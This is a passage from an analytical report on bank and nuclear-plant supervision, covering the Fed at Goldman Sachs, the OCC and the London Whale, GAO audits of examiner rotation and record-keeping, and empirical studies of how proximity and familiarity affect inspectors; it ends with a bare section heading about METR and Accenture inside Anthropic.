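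This evidence suggests that the problem went beyond Goldman, but it does not show how common the problem was. Segarra chose what to record and has no tape of some important meetings, the journalists chose the extracts, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters. Dudley testified that the Federal Reserve had increased both public and private enforcement since the crisis, so its supervisors were willing to act against some banks. But counting enforcement actions would not show how often superiors talked examiners out of their findings.

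The recordings are also weak evidence that time spent at a bank makes examiners deferential. The business-line specialists were generally more protective of Goldman, and they had worked at the Fed for years, while Segarra was new. But they also had a different job, and may have wanted the firm's goodwill because they needed its managers to explain the business. Silva, who pressed Segarra hardest, was new to supervision. Separating these causes requires data on many examiners, which other researchers have since collected.

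### What the Fed changed

Several of the reforms Dudley described to the senators came from Beim's report and were not a response to Segarra's recordings. The New York Fed had hired more specialists and moved senior staff, apparently including Silva, into front-line posts at the banks. It still moved examiners to another firm after three to five years. Teams had to spend more time at headquarters, a milder step than the OCC's plan to move its examiners out of the banks. Speaking up now counted in examiners' annual reviews, as Beim had suggested.

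The larger change was in who made the decisions. The Fed-wide committee that oversees supervision of the largest firms had 16 members, only three of them from the New York Fed, and Dudley said no single person or Reserve Bank could now settle an important matter. The Fed also had examiners from different teams compare more banks side by side. These measures limit what a team leader can decide, but he can still keep a finding from reaching the committee.

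The Fed announced a review of its supervision the day before the hearing. Dudley said it would cover whether the committee received all the information it needed, and Senator Joe Manchin said it would also consider how to treat employees with "divergent views". Segarra had asked Silva for roughly the right to put a dissenting finding on file before a superior overruled it, and none of the steps in Dudley's opening statement gave examiners that right. The OCC's current practice, which requires examiners to record why they left out a proposed finding, comes closer to it.

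Adding reviewers from elsewhere can also delay action. Beim's interviewees complained that colleagues vetted ideas to death, and at SVB the draft agreement was still going through approvals when the bank failed.

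## The OCC at JPMorgan and its plan to move examiners out of banks

In early 2012, the OCC's examiners at JPMorgan Chase did not notice that the bank's traders had built up an enormous position until they learned of it from the news. The position went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. Examiners at Goldman Sachs and Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, noticed at least part of the problem but ran into difficulties when they tried to act on it.

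The OCC had a permanent team at the bank throughout. That June, in testimony to the House about the loss, the OCC (2012) called its "continuous, onsite presence" at the 19 largest banking companies the foundation of its supervision. Eighteen months later, a group of mostly foreign supervisors advised the agency to move most of these examiners out of the banks. The OCC adopted the idea, then dropped it in 2017.

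### How the examiners missed the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Alongside its conservative investments, it traded credit derivatives in London, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. These trades grew large enough to disturb credit markets around the world and became known as the "London Whale" trades. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), for which staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and interviewed people at the bank and its regulators.

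In December 2011 JPMorgan's chief executive and chief financial officer told the office to shrink the portfolio, because new international rules would soon affect how much capital the bank needed. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick 2014), the two executives also wanted the traders to keep costs down and still be able to profit if companies unexpectedly went bankrupt. These goals were hard to meet together because selling a large position quickly is expensive. The traders chose to add "long" positions, which gain when companies look more creditworthy. The subcommittee objected to the bank's description of these purchases as reducing risk.

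A shortage of examiners probably wasn't the problem. According to a review that the OCC (2013) commissioned, its large-bank programme had about 620 examiners, an average of about 33 for each of the 19 companies in the programme. JPMorgan had the largest bank in the country. At some US banks, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC together had more than 100 dedicated examiners.

From late January through March 2012, while the traders were pursuing their new strategy, JPMorgan did not send the OCC the required monthly reports on the Chief Investment Office. These reports covered the office's performance and its internal checks on the values that traders had assigned to their positions (Metrick, 2019). The OCC's examiners did not ask for the missing reports, and news stories on 6 April took them by surprise.

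Examiners' power to request documents doesn't help if they don't notice that one is missing. Anyone with a list of expected reports could have spotted the gap from an office outside the bank. Examiners at the bank's New York headquarters were also unlikely to overhear anything useful, because the traders were in London.

The reports might not have been enough anyway. The subcommittee concluded that traders hid large losses for months through the way they valued their positions, and that the bank's valuation practices were too weak to stop them. Internal checks of those values could have falsely reassured the examiners.

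Other signs came from the bank's risk limits. The Chief Investment Office exceeded the limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period under normal conditions, and the bank raised the limit temporarily. The bank then approved a new model that gave a lower estimate and left the limit unchanged, so the traders could take more risk. The office also repeatedly exceeded limits on its exposure to changes in the price of credit. The subcommittee criticised the failure to investigate these breaches.

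According to the subcommittee, the bank minimised the OCC's oversight of the portfolio between 2006 and 2009, while the portfolio was growing, and resisted the results of an OCC examination in 2010. In early 2012 it told the agency that the portfolio would shrink. Examiners who believed this had less reason to ask for the missing figures, much as the inspectors at Davis-Besse stopped asking about leaks that the owner had already explained.

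The subcommittee found that even after the news broke, the bank gave the OCC limited or incorrect information and updated it only when losses were about to become public. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, at first dismissed the affair as a "tempest in a teapot". The subcommittee rejected the bank's claim that the portfolio had been "fully transparent to the regulators". It found that the bank had dodged the OCC's oversight and that the oversight itself had failed.

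In January 2013, about nine months after the first stories, the OCC (2013) issued a cease-and-desist order, to which the bank consented, for unsafe practices and breaches of law or regulation. The OCC said the bank's internal controls had failed to identify and prevent the trading. Auditors then examined the regulators. Treasury OIG (2014) concluded that the OCC needed to strengthen its supervision of trading activities, and Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) drew lessons from the Fed's own supervision of the same office.

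The subcommittee made seven recommendations, none of them about where examiners should be based. Five were about improving data and records on derivatives, making valuations sounder, and investigating broken limits and any new model that sharply lowers a bank's estimate of its risk. The other two were about restrictions on banks' trading and the capital they hold against derivatives.

### The case for moving out

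The idea of moving examiners out of banks came from the review the OCC published in December 2013. Thomas Curry, then Comptroller of the Currency (the head of the OCC), had asked for an outside opinion on how the agency supervised large and midsize banks. Jonathan Fiechter, who had worked at the OCC and the International Monetary Fund, led a team of current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore. They started from the financial crisis that began in 2007, which the largest banks in their countries had come through well.

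The reviewers found that examiners based at a bank talked easily with its managers but had less contact with colleagues at other banks. The head of each team moved every five years, but some team members stayed at the same bank much longer. The reviewers thought these examiners could "get stale" and become too familiar with the bank's middle managers, which would at least create a perception of capture. Examiners who rarely see another bank also have little to compare theirs with, and may assume that its controls are adequate.

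Bankers complained to the reviewers that different OCC teams treated similar problems differently. They also wanted to hear more about how other banks managed risk, which examiners can only tell them after seeing other banks. The reviewers expected a shared office to help with both and to make it easier for specialists to work on several banks, at a time when a large share of senior examiners were close to retirement.

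The foreign agencies already worked more like this. They kept a larger share of their risk specialists in central teams, and at one agency the specialists spent more than 30% of their large-bank review time comparing banks on a single subject. International studies had found no evidence that assigning more examiners to a bank, beyond some minimum, improved supervision proportionately. Some G20 supervisors had fewer than ten people dedicated to a large bank.

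The reviewers accepted that working at a bank gave examiners easier access to its managers and information systems. They wanted to continue the practice "on a much smaller scale" and to leave teams at banks where the OCC had few other staff nearby.

The evidence behind this advice was thin. The team spent nine days on site, did not study the OCC's handbooks in detail, and said that it could not analyse any area in depth. The OCC had chosen the reviewers' countries partly because their large banks ranked among the world's safest. That is a good reason to listen to their supervisors, but it doesn't show that where examiners worked kept the banks safe, since the countries' banks and rules differ in many other ways. The reviewers' point about isolation is stronger than their point about capture, because even a fully independent examiner cannot compare a bank with others she never sees.

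The reviewers also noticed that the OCC's lead experts, senior specialists who follow one kind of risk across many large banks, had no clear way to take a disagreement with the head of a bank's team to more senior officials. A shared office would not have solved this problem. Segarra's dispute with her team leader at the New York Fed was a disagreement of this kind. The reviewers recommended a formal route for such disagreements and more specialists reporting directly to the lead experts.

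### Rent, travel and lunch

Curry promised implementation plans within 120 days. The OCC planned to leave a few examiners in each bank and move the rest into regional teams that could look for risks common to several banks. Fiechter had told reporters that this would be hard in places with one national bank and few others, where examiners would have to fly in regularly. According to American Banker, Fiechter sensed that everyone at the OCC supported at least the aim of bringing examiners together more often.

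The move had hardly begun when Joseph Otting, a former banker, became Comptroller in late 2017. In his second week he announced that it was "not practical" to continue. American Banker reported that the OCC cited the price of office space in Manhattan and the time examiners would lose travelling between government offices and the banks. At that point 517 examiners worked inside banks, up from 430 in 2015, but they made up about 65% of the large-bank examiners in both years. Because Curry's plan was never tested, nobody can compare results before and after it.

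The New York Fed was also slow to move its examiners. By late 2017 only a small number of the roughly 200 had moved from the banks to its own offices, according to an unnamed person familiar with the process. It still intended to move the others.

Keith Noreika, a former bank lawyer who ran the OCC for several months before Otting, had already paused the plan. He thought moving out made sense in smaller cities such as Pittsburgh but not in New York, where rents were too high. Fiechter had expected problems in places without other OCC staff. Both objections can be right, but New York's big banks are close together, so examiners there would find it easiest to share an office and compare notes.

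Noreika also denied that working inside a bank leads to capture. He said the OCC's rooms were "entirely sacred space" and bankers could not have lunch with the examiners, though he added that his own dealings with examiners, as a lawyer, had been limited. A ban on shared lunches may prevent friendships, but Beim heard at the New York Fed that examiners also deferred to bankers to get information, which they would still need if they worked outside the bank.

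Moving out could also reduce examiners' work to reading what a bank sends them and rarely testing it. Examiners who have to travel to meetings may hold fewer of them, and may miss the informal explanations that managers give in corridors. The JPMorgan case shows how little examiners learn when they depend on a bank's regular reports, but the OCC's examiners came to depend on them while based at the bank. How often examiners test what a bank tells them probably matters more than where they work.

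The count of 517 dates from before the pandemic, so it is a poor guide to where examiners work today. The OCC can still choose how much examining to do inside banks, so a future Comptroller could revive Curry's plan. The OCC's merger of its large-bank and smaller-bank units may also achieve some of the plan's aims.

### Rotation rules that covered under a quarter of staff

Otting pointed to other protections when he dropped the plan, especially the regular rotation of examiners between banks. The GAO was then auditing those protections and published its report in January 2019. It interviewed 69 people in the OCC's large-bank unit and read the files of three examinations, a sample too small to represent the whole agency.

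The five-year rotation limit applied only to the examiner in charge of each large bank. Team leads, who each run the work on one kind of risk, had to change positions after ten years but could stay at the same bank. Someone could therefore lead a bank's credit team for ten years and then its asset management team for another ten. Deputy comptrollers, who each oversee several large banks, had no rotation requirement, though those in the job in 2018 had served about three and a half years on average.

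As of August 2018, the rotation policy applied to 23.2% of the large-bank unit's staff, the managers responsible for daily supervisory decisions. The OCC's agreement with its staff union excluded everyone else. Officials wanted to extend the policy but had no timetable. Fiechter's team had advised rotating all examination staff, as the Australian, Canadian and Singaporean agencies did, because the staff who spent years at one bank were mostly below the top level. The NRC's seven-year limit applies to every resident inspector.

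A reasonable argument for rotating mainly the people in charge is that they sign the letters to the bank and can overrule everyone else, so a captured leader does more damage than a captured junior examiner. Rotating everyone also loses knowledge, and Fiechter's team warned against replacing several senior people at a bank at the same time. But a new leader relies on the staff who already know the bank, and if they have come to see it as its managers do, the leader will probably hear the managers' view first.

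The OCC's risk office nevertheless used compliance with the rotation rules as one of its only two indicators of capture. The other was the tone of press coverage. The agency could comply fully with the rules while more than three-quarters of its large-bank staff never had to move. Neither the risk office nor the risk committee formally analysed whether cancelling the relocation plan would make capture more likely, although the chief risk officer and other committee members knew of the decision before it was announced.

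### Findings that disappeared from the files

Another safeguard is vetting, in which colleagues review findings before the bank sees them. The GAO could not tell how well this worked at the OCC because much of the evidence was gone. OCC rules required staff to delete earlier drafts once a letter to a bank was final. In one examination, the file names showed that the final letter was the ninth version, and the previous eight no longer existed.

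In two of the three examinations, the files showed that examiners had proposed matters requiring attention that never reached the bank. In one of these cases, the bank had started work on the problem and another regulator planned to review it, which may have been a good reason to drop the finding. But the files did not record how the decision was made. Under these rules, an auditor reviewing a team like the one at Goldman Sachs could have learned that a finding was dropped, but not who had argued against it.

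The files also held little about what banks said to examiners. Of the 69 people interviewed, 67 said they met bank officials regularly during examinations, and 33 said their teams discussed the findings with the bank at a preliminary meeting before the formal closing one. Six said that what they heard at the preliminary meeting could change the findings. These meetings let banks correct factual errors, but they also give managers a chance to persuade examiners in private to soften a finding. None of the three files contained minutes of such meetings.

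Banks could also bypass the examiners. Staff told the GAO that bank officials sometimes contacted the OCC's executives directly, and six said some executives dealt with the bank themselves and might not tell the examiners. The OCC did not require executives to record these conversations, so the GAO could not determine whether any had taken place during the examinations it studied.

A related concern was informal recommendations, which banks do not have to act on. OCC policy forbids examiners from using one as a milder first step when a problem deserves a formal finding. But some bankers receive bonuses for avoiding formal findings, which gives them a reason to push for a recommendation instead. Because the OCC did not count its recommendations, it could not tell whether some teams were using them in place of findings.

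Before Fiechter's review, the OCC had already created a way for examiners to appeal when they disagreed with their team. An appeal could lead to an investigation by the agency's ombudsman, who reports to the Comptroller and works outside the chain of supervision. Appeals were not anonymous, but OCC guidance prohibits retaliation. Segarra's employer also had an ombudsman, so having such a process does not guarantee that people will trust it.

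### Shares, relatives and future jobs

OCC examiners file a yearly disclosure of their investments, their previous employers, and any relatives who work at banks. The agency generally bars employees from owning bank shares. If an employee has a connection to a bank, ethics officials can issue a recusal, an order not to work on that bank or part of it. For example, an examiner who used to work for a bank cannot examine it for two years.

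Between 2011 and 2017, the OCC recorded 3,622 recusals in its large-bank unit. Officials wrote no comments on 1,679 of them, or 46%. They narrowed the scope of 47 recusals that concerned bank pensions and gave no reason for 32 of those. Supervisors did not have to check for recusals when they assigned people to a bank, because the OCC relied on employees to mention them. This mattered most for the roughly 17% of large-bank staff who were not assigned to one particular bank. The Federal Reserve's scheduling software already warned managers about recusals automatically.

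Disclosure cannot reveal a job that an examiner hopes to get, so the OCC also checks on examiners who leave. The lead examiner of a large bank may not take paid work there for a year after leaving the OCC. When someone joins a bank they recently examined, a colleague who covers another bank reviews their work for signs of favouritism. From 2015 to 2017, 86 departing employees said they were going to banks or related companies, and 59 had heard of the job through personal connections or from the bank itself. The OCC carried out 16 of these reviews and missed three that its procedures seemed to require. One of the 16 raised possible violations, which the agency referred to the Treasury's inspector general.

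These figures are weak evidence of how many examiners go easy on a future employer, because a reviewer who can spot an unsupported conclusion would still struggle to notice a question that the examiner chose not to ask.

### Nine recommendations

The GAO made nine recommendations, and the OCC rejected five. The OCC objected mainly that more record-keeping would take examiners' time away from examinations without improving supervision. The GAO accepted that records take time but noted that the Federal Reserve already documented the meetings at which its staff debated findings. The statuses below come from the GAO's tracking.

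| What the GAO recommended | The OCC's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Record the discussions behind important decisions | Rejected: files already explain the conclusions, and notes would take too long | Implemented |
| Keep drafts of key documents | Rejected: drafts serve little purpose and make files harder to search | Implemented |
| Record conversations with banks that affect decisions | Rejected: costly, and may not improve supervision | Implemented |
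| Track informal recommendations | Rejected: banks do not have to follow them | Open |
| Explain changes to recusals and record waivers separately | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Implemented |
| Check for conflicts of interest when assigning staff | Rejected: employees should remain responsible | Open |
| Update the instructions for reviewing departing examiners' work | Agreed | Implemented |
| Assess the ethics programme regularly | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Implemented |
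| Treat capture as more than a risk to reputation | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Implemented |

"Implemented" is a generous description of the first three recommendations. In 2022 the OCC showed the GAO more detailed rules on documents and a revised form on which examiners must explain why a proposed finding did not reach the bank. It later added internal checks that staff were following these requirements. The GAO accepted the changes as meeting all three recommendations, reasoning that examiners *could* mention internal debates or conversations with the bank in their explanations. Its account of the changes does not mention any requirement to keep drafts or take minutes.

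The OCC's new form should reveal when a finding has been dropped, but it may not reveal when colleagues have weakened one. Silva's preferred wording on Goldman's conflicts policy would still have produced a finding, so an examiner filling in the form would have had nothing to explain.

The OCC has made little progress on the two open recommendations. In October 2022 it repeated that examiners need not follow up on informal recommendations, and said its internal reviews had found no misuse of them. By then it had an electronic system in which supervisors could look up recusals, but in October 2024 officials reported delays in adding that information to the process for assigning staff.

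## What studies measure about presence, familiarity and rotation

Investigators examined Davis-Besse, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan because something had gone wrong there. These cases show how supervision can fail, but not how often it fails or whether inspectors who spend years at a firm miss more than visiting inspectors do. To answer those questions, researchers have analysed thousands of inspections, mostly of banks.

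Inspection records can mislead researchers in two ways. Agencies send more inspectors where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make inspection look like a cause of risk. Inspectors also write the records, so, as with the NRC's residents, a fall in recorded violations may mean a better plant or a less careful inspector. George Ball, who studied inspections of medical device factories, made this criticism of earlier research on complacent inspectors, according to the trade magazine Today's Medical Developments. A convincing study needs a change in inspection that was unrelated to the firm's condition, or a measure of harm that the inspector doesn't record.

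### An office that lost its supervisors

In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In September 1983 the office for Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, mainly to be easier to reach. It offered its staff little help with moving, and 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 S&Ls between them. Examinations per S&L fell by 28%, and most of the examinations that still took place lasted less than a day.

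The move had nothing to do with the condition of the S&Ls, so it came close to an experiment. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) compared federally chartered S&Ls in the district with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules under different supervisors. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, construction and similar investments, which Congress had recently opened to S&Ls. Before the move, this share followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards it rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the unsupervised district, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The unsupervised S&Ls also grew 15% to 21% more and used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger.

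The region's oil economy does not seem to explain this, because similar commercial banks in the district, which had other supervisors, did not take more risk. S&Ls in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. The gap stopped widening in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures, costing about $5.4 billion, to the lapse, though they describe the calculation as naive.

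For a regulator deciding where to put its staff, the study's chief weakness is that supervision almost disappeared. The study is strong evidence for having supervisors, but the ones who resigned had been visitors, so it is little help in judging whether residents would do better. It also can't be used to predict the effect of the NRC's 38% cut in baseline inspection. The number of S&L examinations fell by a smaller percentage, but the S&Ls also lost nearly all their supervisors, whereas every nuclear plant keeps its residents.

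### Big banks in small districts

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studied a smaller difference in supervision. Each Reserve Bank supervises the banking groups in its own district and pays most attention to the largest. A bank among the largest in one district may be the same size as a bank that ranks well down in another, and it gets more attention only because the other banks in its district are smaller. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that the five largest groups in a district receive 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than groups of similar size outside their district's top five.

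Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks, which were closely watched, had bad-loan ratios roughly 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings and share prices were steadier. They estimated that 20% more supervisory hours lowered earnings volatility by 9% to 10%, which made a bank safer by about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of additional capital. The top-ranked banks grew about as fast as the others and were about as profitable.

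Banks report their own bad loans, but closer supervision usually makes them report more, so lenient record-keeping is unlikely to explain the result. A more serious objection is that the largest bank in a region may be safer for other reasons, such as loyal customers or weak competition. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits and tried other controls, but concede they can't rule this out. They also worked for the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer.

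The finding applies fairly well to permanent bank teams, because the hours cover everything supervisors do at large banks, including meeting regularly with managers and reading internal reports. But Hirtle and colleagues cannot say which of these activities reduced risk. Their result therefore does not settle the argument over the OCC's abandoned relocation plan, since a team in a government office could have worked the same hours.

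### How much depends on the inspector

In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to estimate how often plants broke the rules, allowing for violations that inspectors missed.

Comparing inspectors' counts at the same plants can help separate how often a plant breaks rules from how often an inspector misses violations. Suppose one inspector records eight violations at plant A and four at plant B, and a colleague records four at A and two at B. Both find twice as many at A, which suggests that A breaks more rules. The colleague finds half as many as the first inspector at each plant, which suggests that she misses half of the violations he catches. Feinstein's model also allowed a violation to persist from one inspection to the next, so a later inspection could reveal what an earlier one had missed. He used it to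 rank plants by their tendency to break rules and to study how much detection rates varied.

Any such model is limited because it mainly compares inspectors with one another. If they all overlook the same fault, as at Davis-Besse, the fault doesn't enter the data until something breaks. The inspections are also more than 35 years old. Studies of today's residents still need to allow for missed violations, though, since the number of findings dropped after the NRC retrained inspectors in 2015.

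None of these studies directly compares residents with visitors. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 banking groups between 2005 and 2023. It predicts each group's rating from its previous rating and its public financial data, which explain 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. It treats the gap between predicted and actual ratings as a sign of what the examiner added.

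The average gap was 0.219 of a grade on a five-point scale. It was 0.027 smaller (about 12% of the average) when examiners worked off-site, and 0.033 smaller (about 15%) when their office was at least 50 miles from the bank. Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners who get close to a bank learn things that its public accounts do not show.

But an examiner who likes a bank's managers will also depart from the model, and the study counts departures in both directions alike. Beyhaghi and colleagues reply that the gaps were largest at privately owned banks, about which the public knows least. They also show that banks with unexpectedly tough ratings cut their assets by 5.9%. That is limited evidence that the ratings were right, because a bank has to respond to a poor rating whether or not it is deserved. The stronger evidence is that bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, against an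 average of 1.3%, after unexpectedly lenient ratings, which suggests that some of the leniency was a mistake.

Fed managers might send examiners on site when they already suspect a problem. To allow for this, Beyhaghi and colleagues compared ratings of the same bank by different examiners. The effect of distance remained, but the effect of working on site weakened. Working on site made little difference at publicly traded banks, which include all eight systemically important US groups. The largest groups also left the sample after 2018. The study is therefore a better guide to small private banks than to banks with permanent teams.

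Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that some examiners are consistently tougher than others. An examiner whose ratings elsewhere were a full grade tougher than predicted was about a quarter of a grade tougher at the next bank. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, likewise found that an examiner's identity helped predict the ratings of banks in the same condition. These differences give regulators a reason to rotate examiners besides the risk of capture, since rotation limits how long a bank keeps a lenient examiner. But rotation can't correct leniency that all examiners share. Ratings were most lenient during the 2007–09 financial crisis, when they were 0.28 of a grade better than predicted, and toughest in 2014.

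### Returning to the same factory

The strongest evidence that familiarity softens inspectors comes from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device factories. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) covers 4,767 inspections over seven years and 2,863 product recalls. Recalls come after the inspection, and the inspector doesn't write them. If an inspector recorded fewer problems on a return visit because the factory had improved, the factory's recalls should have fallen too.

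Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017) that an investigator's first inspection of a factory predicted later recalls well, but repeat inspections by the same investigator did so much less well. The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the investigator reported. The recall rate rose 57% after an investigator's third inspection, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, claimed in *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%.

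There is little data on third and later visits. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first inspections by a given investigator and 1,285 second ones, but only 171 third inspections and 114 later ones, so third and later inspections make up about 6% of the sample. The FDA might also send the same investigator back to factories it already has doubts about, which would raise recalls among repeat visits even if familiarity had no effect. The 20% figure is a projection, because the researchers did not observe the FDA introducing a rotation rule.

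A similar pattern appears in audits of factories that supply global brands. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors recorded fewer violations when someone on the team had visited before. They also recorded fewer when the team was all male or had less experience or training, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

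These are counts of violations, so they have the problem Ball criticised. A returning team may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones the team found last time. That wouldn't explain the other results, since a factory doesn't get safer because a less experienced team turns up. Buyers could have sent their best auditors to the worst factories, but together the results suggest that auditors become stricter with experience of many factories and more lenient with experience of one. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an earlier account of the research, also attributes laxity to "ongoing relationships" and strictness to training and experience.

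Neither study covers resident inspectors, who have far more contact with a plant than an investigator on a third visit. The effect probably runs in the same direction for residents, because they have more opportunity to form relationships and get used to faults. Its size can't be inferred, since nobody knows how many FDA visits are equivalent to a year at a nuclear plant. The finding on payment matters little for NRC residents, whose pay doesn't come directly from the plant, but it matters more for private evaluators if the company they assess pays them.

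### State and federal examiners at one bank

Agencies can also differ in how strictly they treat the same firm. Many state-chartered banks in the US alternate between a state examiner and a federal one on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this arrangement to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bank. The comparison is fair because neither agency can pick only the sound banks and a bank's condition usually changes little between examinations. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The banks where state examiners were most lenient, relative to federal ones, were more likely to get into severe difficulty later, which suggests that the federal examiners were not simply being harsh.

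Agarwal and colleagues attributed the difference to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for banks. Kandrac and Schlusche add that banks examined on this schedule put off corrections until the stricter supervisors arrived. A bank or plant that knows when a lenient inspector will leave could instead hurry to settle its problems before the successor starts.

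The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, so it excluded the banks that have permanent teams. It also measured the effect of an examiner's agency, not of how long the examiner had known the bank. Concern for the local economy may still influence resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who live nearby, though their pay and promotion depend on a federal agency.

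*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same schedule to measure the effects of strict supervision in a crisis. When the 2007–09 crisis began, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a more lenient state one. Early scrutiny tended to continue, because banks that examiners identified early as troubled got more attention throughout the crisis, according to 2026 slides for the paper. Stricter supervision made banks admit to more losses, and regulators closed failing banks sooner and at less cost to the deposit insurance fund. It could also reduce lending. An inspector who escalates everything can therefore cause harm as well as prevent it, and a lenient one may sometimes protect borrowers as well as the bank.

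### Moves between regulators and banks

An examiner can also go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced moves between regulators and industry using more than 35,000 CVs that current and former bank regulators had posted on a networking website. About 10% of the people in the sample made such a move each year, according to the economist John Cochrane's blog (2014).

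Lucca and colleagues compared states and found that when enforcement was intense, more people left regulation and even more joined. If examiners traded leniency for jobs, more of them should leave for industry when enforcement is light. The researchers argue that banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when enforcement is strict, an explanation they call "regulatory schooling".

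Total numbers of moves cannot show whether a particular examiner softened a finding before applying for a job. Regulators could be strict on average while a few of those overseeing the most attractive employers were not. People who post CVs online may also be the ones most interested in moving. The result does apply to examiners at the largest banks, who belong to the same job market, but it does not rule out leniency in any one team. Unlike the study, the OCC's reviews of departing examiners look at individuals.

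### The cost of rotation, and what to set against it

Part of the case for rotation rests on what examiners say about their colleagues. In 2024, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the GAO criticised the FDIC for leaving case managers with the same institutions for long periods and cited reports of inappropriate informal meetings. Ball's recall data are better evidence, but they come from investigators who visit a factory and leave. An FDA investigator who moves to another factory loses the memory of one or two visits, while a nuclear resident who moves loses several years of knowledge about which pumps fail, which supervisors cut corners and which employees will speak frankly. Using the 20% fall in recalls to estimate the benefit of rotating residents would therefore leave out most of the knowledge lost.

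Researchers have rarely measured that drawback directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The 250 people who came to the Dallas district in 1986 knew nothing about the local S&Ls, yet the S&Ls stopped adding risk when they arrived. Enforcement actions rose by 76% over the previous year, and staff made more than 500 criminal referrals. This suggests that supervisors can catch many problems at institutions they don't know. But these S&Ls had gone two years with hardly any supervision, and many of their problems must have been obvious. Kandrac and Schlusche think the visitors would have achieved more if they had known the S&Ls. They suggest that the gap in risk later narrowed partly because newly hired permanent supervisors got to know them.

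The Fed ratings data also suggest that local knowledge matters. Distant examiners' ratings stay closer to what public data predict. An examiner new to a bank may start from much the same position, since newness, like distance, deprives an examiner of informal information. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite research by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, who found that banks took more risk after supervisory offices closed, leaving their examiners further away.

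Inspectors who move from one reactor to another keep their general knowledge of how reactors fail, and *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* suggests that this kind of knowledge makes auditors stricter. But an inspector may resign to avoid moving again, and a beginner may replace her. In the Dallas district in 1984, 43% of examiners were trainees, compared with 22% across all the Federal Home Loan Bank districts, according to Kandrac and Schlusche. Bank regulators have also found it harder to keep new staff. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, but only 64% of those who started in 2008.

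A second example uses invented numbers to compare the costs and benefits. Suppose a resident detects 30% of a plant's problems on arrival, rising steadily to 60% over two years as she learns the plant. She escalates 90% of what she finds at first, but this share falls by a fixed number of percentage points each year as she grows familiar with the staff. The table gives the share of all problems she both detects and escalates, averaged over her posting.

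| Length of posting | Escalation falls 2 points a year | Escalation falls 5 points a year | Escalation falls 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 43% | 41% | 37% |
| 5 years | 46% | 41% | 34% |
| 7 years | 46% | 40% | 29% |

If familiarity lowers the resident's escalation rate slowly, moving her every three years wastes some of what she has learned. If it lowers the rate quickly, a seven-year posting catches about a fifth less than a three-year posting. Between those extremes, the length of the posting hardly matters. In every case, she escalates more than the 27% that the visitor in the earlier example escalated. The studies do not measure how fast a resident's escalation rate falls, so they cannot show whether the NRC's seven-year limit is better than a limit of five or three years.

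The quality of the replacement may matter more. If each new resident is a trainee who needs four years instead of two to reach 60%, the three-year figure in the middle column drops from 41% to 34%, a larger difference than any change in posting length makes in that column. The benefit of a short rotation therefore depends on having enough experienced people to rotate.

In 2026 US bank regulators were short of experienced examiners. *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover*, by Alix, reports that the FDIC's staff shrank by 20% in 2025. It also reports a survey in which 35% of bank leaders, and 42% of those at FDIC-supervised banks, said their latest examiner was inexperienced compared with previous years. These are the opinions of the people being examined, and they concern turnover rather than rotation. But a bank whose examiner resigns gets a new one, as it would under a rotation rule,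 and if the agency has to hire from outside, the new examiner may not have examined a bank before.

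## METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

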